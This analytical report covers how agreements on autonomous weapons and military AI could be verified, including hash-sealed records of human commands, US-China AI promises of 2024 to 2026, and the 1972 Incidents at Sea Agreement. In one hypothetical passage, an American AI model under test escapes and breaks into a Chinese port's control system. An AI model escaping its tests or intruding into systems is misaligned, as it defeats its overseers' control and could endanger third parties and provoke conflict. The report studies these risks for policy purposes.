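If arming becomes twice as fast, the rival needs much better detection, but the deal fails if inspections reveal more than about a third as much militarily valuable information as it could tolerate before. Coe and Vaynman assume rounds so short that an attempt to arm seldom succeeds within one. If a weapon can be switched to autonomous attack in minutes, meeting that assumption would require monitoring it almost continuously. However, the level of detection needed may be low, because switching existing drones to autonomous attack might not change the balance of power much.

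The two requirements conflict most when a weapon is small, quick to produce at many sites and similar to civilian goods, or is kept near other secrets. Targeting software has all of these characteristics. An inspector who studied it closely enough to rule out autonomous attack could also learn how to fool it.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would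 have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its small stocks.

Negotiators can reduce the trade-off, as the INF talks show. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty limited inspectors to agreed places. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

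These cases are good evidence that leaders worry about what inspectors might learn, but three periods chosen by the researchers cannot show how often that worry decides the outcome. The worry is also not always sound. Soviet political leaders, for example, dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

### Military and civilian technology

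*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off severe. It classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Monitors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
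| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits, with several ways to check them | Warships: limits checked by intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones from 2006, cyber weapons: no limits agreed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Of the five technologies there, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the same zone and the problems of controlling it to be "insurmountable".

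That forecast goes further than the study's data. AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the study leaves out those that only improve other weapons. Five cases is also a small sample, and states may have refused to limit drones or cyber weapons because these weapons are so useful. Autonomy raises a different problem, because an observer who could recognise a military drone on sight still could not tell whether a person had to approve its attacks.

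Two studies co-written by Vaynman differ on why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change that made military missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets. The Soviet Union had begun putting its military missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. Both changes probably helped. If design matters this much, states could make a rule on autonomy easier to check by building their autonomous weapons differently from their piloted ones.

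### Limits on hardware and numbers

The simplest way around the software problem is to ban a whole class of weapon, whatever software it runs. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Gubrud and Altmann likewise think inspectors could easily verify a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since most would have no room for a crew.

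Such a ban would also take away the remotely piloted drones that many armies now depend on, so they would be much more tempted to cheat than under a rule on autonomy alone. It would also have to deal with civilian drones that someone could arm quickly. A numerical cap would take less away from armies, but it would limit only how many drones could be made autonomous overnight.

CNAS also considers restricting specialised AI chips. This could work if a prohibited capability needed scarce hardware, but the Russian drone that Ukrainian investigators examined in July reportedly carried a small Nvidia computer.

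### Sealed records of human commands

Gubrud and Altmann take a different approach. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, so they propose to check afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. It would work as follows:

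1. The operator's console records the period just before an attack, including what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the codes of the physical keys assigned to the operator and commander.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a "glass box" on the console, whose design is open to all, stores a hash of this record with the exact time. The state keeps the record itself.
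3. A second glass box on the weapon logs when it fires and receives the console's code over the communications link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly check the boxes and copy the codes into an archive.
5. If another state plausibly alleges an autonomous attack, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the archived hash.

This reduces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the archive holds only meaningless strings and a state opens a record only in an inquiry. Gubrud suggests that inspectors might also check a few records at random. States would still have to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors visit it, so a rival with a spy among the inspectors could learn how many weapons the state has and where they are.

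Suppose two states, A and B, have joined the scheme. One of A's drones fires a missile at a lorry and kills six civilians, and B alleges that the drone selected the target.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:07:05 | The operator marks the lorry as a target | Nothing yet |
| 14:07:20 | The operator orders the attack | Console: hash of the record, with the time |
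| 14:07:23 | The drone fires | Drone: time of firing and a hash of its own data |
| 14:07:24 | The console's code reaches the drone | Drone: the console's code |

A hands over its record, and the hash matches. This is strong evidence that nobody has changed the record since 14:07:20, that the console issued an order three seconds before the drone fired, and that the two were in contact. A could not have invented the record after B complained. If the drone's box had recorded a shot with no order before it, that would strongly support B's allegation. If A said it had lost the file, the archive would still prove that a record had existed, but not what it contained.

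The match does not prove who gave the order, because someone else could have used the operator's key. It also does not prove that the recording was genuine. If A had rigged the console to issue commands automatically and play staged video, the box would have sealed the fake recording too. The scheme therefore depends on inspectors finding such tampering before the attack.

The record also doesn't show whether the operator exercised any judgement in the fifteen seconds between marking the lorry and ordering the attack. Software may have suggested the target. Gubrud and Altmann want a stricter rule that would require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment. Investigators could use the video to judge whether the commander met that standard, and a court might use it to assign blame, but the hash shows only that the video is unaltered.

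The scheme also cannot account for a drone that A never registered, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys the box it carries. It assumes that a person orders each attack, whereas the Geneva draft of December 2025 may let a commander set limits in advance instead. The scheme could be adapted to that rule by sealing the limits before launch and later comparing them with the drone's flight data. Gubrud and Altmann call their proposal a conceptual sketch, and it would need trials under jamming and battle damage before anyone could rely on it.

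### Inspections and trials

On-site inspectors can count weapons, check seals and look for undeclared control stations, but they cannot confirm that the software stays unchanged after they leave. CNAS suggests using devices to monitor the software continuously, or building the restriction into the hardware. It also warns that if a state updated its weapons for innocent reasons just before a conflict, a monitoring alert might convince its rival that it was breaking out of the agreement.

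A state could also demonstrate its weapons in trials, where observers might watch a drone find a target, wait for permission and break off when the operator cuts the link. This would show that the drone can follow the rule with the software it carries that day, but not that it always will. Trials reveal more about reliability, which matters to states that worry more about accidents than cheating. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a voluntary international group to set shared tests for AI weapons, including tests of how well they perform in unfamiliar surroundings. Each government would test its own systems, which would protect its secrets but give a suspicious rival little reason to believe the results.

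Rules on visible conduct can be verified with less access. CNAS proposes that states agree on how uncrewed warships should behave near other vessels. Any captain could see a breach, whatever code caused it. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend regulating behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but they concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Satellites and captured weapons

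Gubrud and Altmann expect national intelligence to catch the largest violations. They argue that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need long development and many tests, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is plausible for a swarm meant to destroy air defences, since satellites might notice the exercises. It is less convincing for a small change to a drone already in use, because an army at war could test the change among thousands of ordinary strikes.

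Investigators can learn things from a captured weapon that they cannot learn from satellites. The Ukrainian investigators did not need Russia's permission to take apart the drone from Zaporizhzhia. Drones that crash into their targets are the hardest to cover with a glass box, but they leave wreckage for the enemy after nearly every attack, so detection may be easier in war than in peace. However, the wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack, as with the Zaporizhzhia drone, and a state could encrypt the drone's memory or design it to erase itself. The side that finds the wreck also usually has an interest in the findings, so outsiders would want to examine the wreck themselves.

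### What applies from work on AI agreements

Recent research on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns large general-purpose models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors counting AI chips in person and re-running a computation to confirm that a state used its chips as it claimed. It mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for agreement. According to the paper, verification would probably be much easier if rules covered only the most capable AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, also deals with large-scale development and deployment. It describes how verification methods can create new weaknesses when states combine them badly.

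Counting chips could help verify compliance with a rule on very large models in military command systems, which may need data centres, but it would do little for a drone that runs its recognition software on a small onboard computer. Re-running a computation looks more useful for weapons. If a state had sealed a hash of its drone's software along with the sensor data from a disputed attack, investigators could run the data through the same software and check whether the software would have fired without an order. The state would first have to give them the software, which would reveal the secrets that Coe and Vaynman expect it to protect.

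## Agreements between two states: the United States and China

It is hard to tell from a weapon whether software or a person orders its attacks, so the United States and China have begun with promises that neither can check. Since November 2024 they have reached three understandings that touch on military AI. All are political commitments at most, with no treaty text, monitoring or stated penalty. An agreement should be easier for two states to sustain than for a larger group, but both must be able to recognise a breach, which depends on how the agreement is worded.

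### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account made the same point. Both accounts also called for prudence in developing military AI, without specifying what that would rule out. Although the presidents signed nothing, their governments cannot easily deny a promise that both published.

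The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI warning system reports forty incoming missiles, a second program recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide approves it. Even if the missiles never existed, both governments could say they had kept the promise, because a human made the decision.

An earlier Western pledge goes further. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" arguably covers the warning system in the example, and "executing" covers software that passes orders to the missile crews. The pledge sets no minimum for what the humans must do, so an officer who only watches the warning system's screen might count as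 involved.

The Lima statement included China, a nuclear power that had not joined the 2022 Western pledge, but its wording was narrower than the pledge's. The statement added little to what the United States had already promised.

Russia is not a party to either promise. It inherited a system called Perimeter from the Soviet Union, which built it to transmit a launch order if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have had to act, so Russia could describe even this system as under human control.

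The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States could oppose the resolution without dropping its own pledge, because a government can accept a principle and still not want the UN to develop it. American officials took a similar position on AI in general the following year.

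### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship.

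Plans for AI talks became public in July. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them. Both are economic officials with no military command.

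Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November, and the two countries would set up a communication channel for SI incidents.

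The Chinese version appears in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight agreed points. The seventh covers AI and includes the same dialogue and channel, with the next round in November. Both the list and Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), use the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, although according to the White House both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead.

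The two sides also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The American text promises only an exchange of views. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. By contrast, Diao Daming of Renmin University said the talks would let the two countries lead global AI governance together, according to 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a Chinese state radio report.

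Neither published text defines an incident. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

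These gaps could matter in the first hours of a crisis. Suppose an American model under test breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. Chinese analysts trace the intrusion to American servers but cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A quick warning from Washington might stop China from retaliating, but American officials would probably have to reveal something about the model and how it escaped for China to believe them. Without agreed terms, they might spend those hours debating whether the break-in counts as an incident.

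A military accident involving AI might fall under either the AI channel or the military one. Below its eight points, Xinhua's list reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum soon on crisis communication and prevention, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed faster work on this. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, officers would presumably call the other military, but the people who understood the software might be on the AI channel.

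### The Shenzhen talks of November 2026

Bessent set out American plans for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

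Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two reports do not necessarily conflict, since a president can accept a rule shared with one rival while rejecting one for the whole world.

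Bessent made the military promise public a day later in a television interview. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent said, but it could just as well refer to civilian AI.

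The evidence for the promise is therefore one side's spoken summary, given by an official whose department does not operate weapons. The two governments have agreed wording on nuclear weapons, but they will have none to consult here if they disagree about what the presidents said.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session of the AI dialogue due by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so each government could count the presidents' conversation as that session. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

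Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, much as the Chinese commentators had predicted in July. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, an early chance to put the promise in writing.

### What the Shenzhen promise would forbid

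AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the promise in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These versions forbid different things. In the table, "involved" means that a person approves the particular decision, action or operation.

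| Situation | Humans in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software detects an attack and fires a large missile salvo in reply | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A general orders an offensive in which 500 drones pick their own targets | Breach | Breach if the attacks count as major | No breach |
| One drone picks out a lorry and destroys it | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
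| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| An officer approves each target that software proposes, after a few seconds | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The broadest version would forbid the automatic guns that both navies already have for defending ships against missiles, which is a good reason to doubt that either president meant it literally. The narrowest version would allow almost every autonomous weapon that states discuss in Geneva, as long as a commander had started the operation.

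"Major" could refer to the size of an attack or to its consequences. An uncrewed boat that fires on a coastguard vessel near a disputed reef might kill two people and start a war. The attack would be small, but it is the kind of event the two governments most need to prevent. A rule could avoid this ambiguity by specifying the situations in which it applies, regardless of the attack's size. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, proposes that both countries require a human to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. His proposal appears in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays led by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution.

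"Involved" is even vaguer, because it could describe a person who orders an attack, approves a target that software has found, watches with a chance to intervene, or wrote the instructions months earlier. In the same essays, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, accepts either human approval or human supervision for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, and would allow more autonomy in some surveillance and logistics. Sun adds that human control has to be demonstrable, because the human role in many systems is often reduced to a formal approval. By that standard, the officer in the table's last row is clearly involved but might not be in control.

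It is also unclear which systems the promise covers. If SI means AI of every kind, the promise covers even the small recognition program on a cheap drone, but if it means systems more capable than people, the promise excludes nearly all the weapons in use today. A weapon that follows a fixed sequence without AI could be excluded under either reading, however autonomous it is. Software that proposes targets might also be excluded, since it does not formally make the decision. A government accused of a breach could therefore dispute the meaning of the promise before anyone examined the evidence.

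### What unofficial experts have contributed

"Track II" talks are held among experts without official authority, so participants can try out ideas that would commit their governments if a minister proposed them. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Members of both delegations wrote the essays in the collection led by Sisson.

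Sisson separates two aims that official statements tend to treat as one. Governance is meant to make a crisis caused by military AI less likely, while preparedness is meant to limit the harm if one happens. A promise to keep humans in control is governance, because it is meant to prevent an attack. A plan for rescuing civilians or repairing a power grid after an attack would be preparedness. An incident channel can serve either aim. It may prevent a crisis if the first call comes before anyone has misread a malfunction, and it may still prevent retaliation after people have died.

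The essay describes a crisis in four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may begin with a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or with a government's decision to use a system provocatively. The system then acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds. If that response also relies on AI, another system could fail. In the port example, a promise about human control would not address the initial fault, but a rule that people must approve any counterattack could still stop the crisis from escalating at the response phase.

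The two governments would have to choose which dangers to deal with first, and Sisson offers three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, but this would leave out any that nobody can predict. Or they could start with the technology closest to military use, but they would have to predict how fast it will develop. Sun prefers to begin with technology near deployment while watching for sudden advances elsewhere.

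The presidents' choices fit none of these methods exactly. In 2024 they began with the decision to use nuclear weapons, where the harm would be greatest but neither side was known to want automation. If they had started with the most mature technology, they would have had to discuss drones, which both armed forces want.

Kahl accepts that verified limits on military AI may be out of reach, and suggests measures that neither side would regret. The two countries could:

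- agree on a shared classification of failures and incidents
- compare how they test military AI, without exchanging code
- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms
- protect their crisis lines from faked voices and messages
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

The first proposal would fill the largest gap in the September channel, because officials could look up whether an event requires a call. The last would strengthen the Lima statement, because a president who controls the decision to launch can still be misled if a rival has tampered with the warnings.

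Some of these proposals resemble official policy. Bessent's speech also mentioned exchanges on testing, and the September agreement includes a channel. Officials may not have taken the ideas from Brookings and Tsinghua, since they are fairly obvious and several other groups promote them. The dialogue shows that American and Chinese specialists can agree on quite detailed proposals even when they explain the rivalry differently. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, for example, attributes much of the mistrust to American export controls and alliances, but still recommends that the two countries exchange safety practices and keep official channels open in a crisis.

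### Are promises this cheap worth making?

A government that does not want software to start a war gives up almost nothing by saying so. Such a statement requires no inspectors, reveals no secrets and does not need the legislature's approval. Both countries would also suffer if a machine's error led to war. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Officials who have already met and agreed on terms should be able to explain an accident faster than strangers could.

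A sceptic would object that the Lima statement required little of either government. Neither president was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, so the statement seems to forbid only what neither side intended. Downs and colleagues would call this very shallow cooperation. The statement is also weak evidence of intentions, because a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces could have affirmed the same sentence, since nobody would be able to check.

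One reply is that intentions can change. A leader who sees no use for automation with thirty minutes to answer a missile attack might want it with only five. In the repeated game, the temptation to cheat would then rise long after both sides had made the promise. Opponents of automation inside each government could point to that promise, and a general who wanted an automatic response would have to ask the president to break a published commitment. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that the Lima statement has yet stopped such a plan. Morrow's finding that shared treaties strengthen restraint offers only indirect support, because the states in that study had ratified binding texts.

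A state that publicly rules out automatic retaliation gives up some deterrence, because an enemy then has more reason to hope that a surprise attack on the state's leadership will succeed. The loss is probably small if the state's submarines would survive the attack.

Xiao argues instead that the Lima statement is a valuable precedent because it shows that rivals can agree on questions of survival. Later events partly support this. In two years the subject widened from the decision to use nuclear weapons to major military actions in general, even though the new American president was wary of guardrails. But the wider promise is weaker in form, as a sceptic would have expected. Both governments put the promise about nuclear weapons in writing, whereas the promise about other military actions, which could restrict weapons they both want, exists only in Bessent's account.

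The two governments' next actions could be better evidence of their commitment than either promise. If one of them used the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own, it would give up some secrecy and damage its reputation, and the other would have some reason to trust its next report. Kahl's rule for peacetime encounters would also test how much they are willing to give up, because it would restrict drones and ships that their forces could otherwise use against each other every week.

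## Rules and channels for handling incidents

Kahl's rule for peacetime encounters belongs to an older type of agreement that regulates how the two sides behave near each other without restricting their weapons. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

### The 1972 agreement

The US and Soviet navies harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Aircraft flew low over warships, ships deliberately bumped each other, and crews staged mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes two of the worst cases. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to stop them from disrupting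 flights from another carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in late 1970.

A summary by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the main clauses:

- ships must avoid collisions and must not interfere with the other side's formations
- ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance from the vessels they are watching
- ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges
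- aircraft may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them
- each side must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft

The agreement also requires ships to use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre near each other. In its first year, the two navies added their own signalling system so that captains without a common language could tell each other what they were about to do.

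Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set fixed minimum distances between ships. According to an essay by the Naval War College historian Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute, they gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, which was still open 45 years later. The agreement requires ships to "remain well clear", so each captain has to judge how far that is.

Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet once a year to review them. *Trust Began With a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) recounts that the first review went well enough to produce a protocol in 1973 covering merchant ships. The naval historian David Winkler explains in a U.S. Naval Institute article that the meetings stayed out of the press, and that American officers stamped their papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet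 admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which would have been much harder for an admiral to say in public.

The reviews also survived a collapse in US-Soviet relations. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy reported eight incidents in sixteen days, after sending the USS Harlan County to watch a Soviet exercise. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand new terms. The review went ahead in Moscow, where the Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans declined the lavish entertainment.

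### How much credit the agreement deserves

Citing an article by a retired American admiral, Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, but does not explain what counted as an incident. Other accounts also describe a decline. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement may not have caused the fall in incidents. The two governments signed it at a summit that also produced the first strategic arms agreements, so relations were already improving. Moss, citing Winkler, lists the Vietnam War among the reasons the two fleets had been operating so close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Reporting may also have changed. Captains who knew that admirals would read their complaints once a year might have reported more incidents, or might have settled small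 ones between themselves.

The responses to particular complaints are better evidence. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. General goodwill would not easily explain such specific changes. However, Lehman was defending a policy that the navy liked. Another good sign is that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident.

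But the eight incidents of April 1980 suggest that conduct worsened when relations did, even with the agreement in force. Soviet warships also bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. That case is less clear, because the Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters and the agreement covers the high seas. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues in a Wilson Center essay that the agreement did not reduce tension and only changed the form of the confrontation. Even if this is true, the agreement could still be a success, since its purpose was to stop sailors from starting a crisis by accident.

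Other governments copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. Another American-Soviet agreement, on dangerous military activities (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), applied the idea to all armed forces operating near each other in peacetime.

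### The weaker record with China

The United States and China have most of the same provisions, spread over three documents.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Yearly confidential talks between the two militaries | A signalling system |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Common signals, which 21 Pacific navies agreed to use | Legal force |
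| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters (2014) | Rules for meetings between ships, including a ban on aiming weapons to simulate an attack, with rules for aircraft added in 2015 | Backing from the two governments as a whole, since only the defence ministries signed |

Dangerous encounters continued under all of them. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, and two tried to snag the cable it was towing. After a Chinese warship came dangerously close to the USS Decatur in 2018, ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, asked what use a voluntary code was if navies ignored it in the tense situations they had written it for.

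The United States and China disagree about what the rules are for. The United States wants its ships and aircraft to operate safely in international waters, while China also wants them to stay out of the zone extending 200 nautical miles from its coast. The Soviet Union had a large ocean-going fleet and wanted freedom of navigation as much as the United States did. The Soviet Union and the United States could also each offer the other something, as when both changed how their aircraft behaved. American ships watch the Chinese coast far more often than Chinese ships watch California, so China has had less to gain from a mutual rule. This may be changing, because a navy that sails further from home has more reason to want such protection, and China had no aircraft carrier in service when Pedrozo was writing.

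Another weakness is that an agreement between navies would not have bound the Chinese civilian agencies responsible for most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, or the two cargo ships that helped obstruct the Impeccable. Publicity has also made it harder to admit fault, because each military now releases videos of the other's behaviour instead of raising its complaints in private.

The most serious explanation is that China's pilots and captains are obeying orders. Winkler quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, who believed that Beijing had told them to be more aggressive so that American forces would leave. If so, better signals would not help much, because there would be no misunderstanding to correct. But that is one American officer's reading, and Chinese behaviour has varied. The Lowy Institute's *Shifting waters* found that China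 had for a time reduced its risky conduct at sea and begun to accept confidence-building measures, while still pressing its claims in safer ways.

Officers from both militaries continued the consultations in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention uncrewed craft.

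### Encounters without crews

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it. The Americans lost the drone. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that the fighter's conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Such encounters are becoming more common at sea. On 10 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit an American uncrewed vessel, a Saildrone, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. According to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026), they did not explain how, and the US military had not yet commented. Two days later Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026), in *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*, reported Ukraine's claim that one of its drone boats had destroyed an enemy drone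 boat with a machine gun. Cazalet (2026), in *The first USV duel*, places the engagement in the Black Sea and identifies the destroyed boat as Russian. In October an uncrewed vessel sailed with an American carrier group for the first time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

These reports show that navies now send uncrewed vessels to places where rivals are likely to meet them. None of the reports shows that software chose to fire, and peacetime rules would not have prevented a battle between two countries at war.

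### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They argue that a human captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war" and set it aside when the situation changes, whereas an autonomous vessel follows its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else. The other side cannot tell whether anyone intended what the vessel did.

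Prize law is a precedent for regulating autonomous craft. European powers developed it from the twelfth century, and it covered which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to captured crews. The rules had to be clear in advance because captains at sea could not ask their governments for instructions. As with other rules on visible conduct, rivals could check whether an autonomous craft followed similar rules without seeing its code.

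A craft could signal that it is autonomous with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. But CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a follow-up study, acknowledges that an observer can confirm only that the light is on, not that the craft is autonomous. A signal that meant only "uncrewed" would be easier to check. A captain who saw it would know that nobody aboard can answer a shouted warning, but also that sinking the vessel would kill nobody, which might make an attack more tempting.

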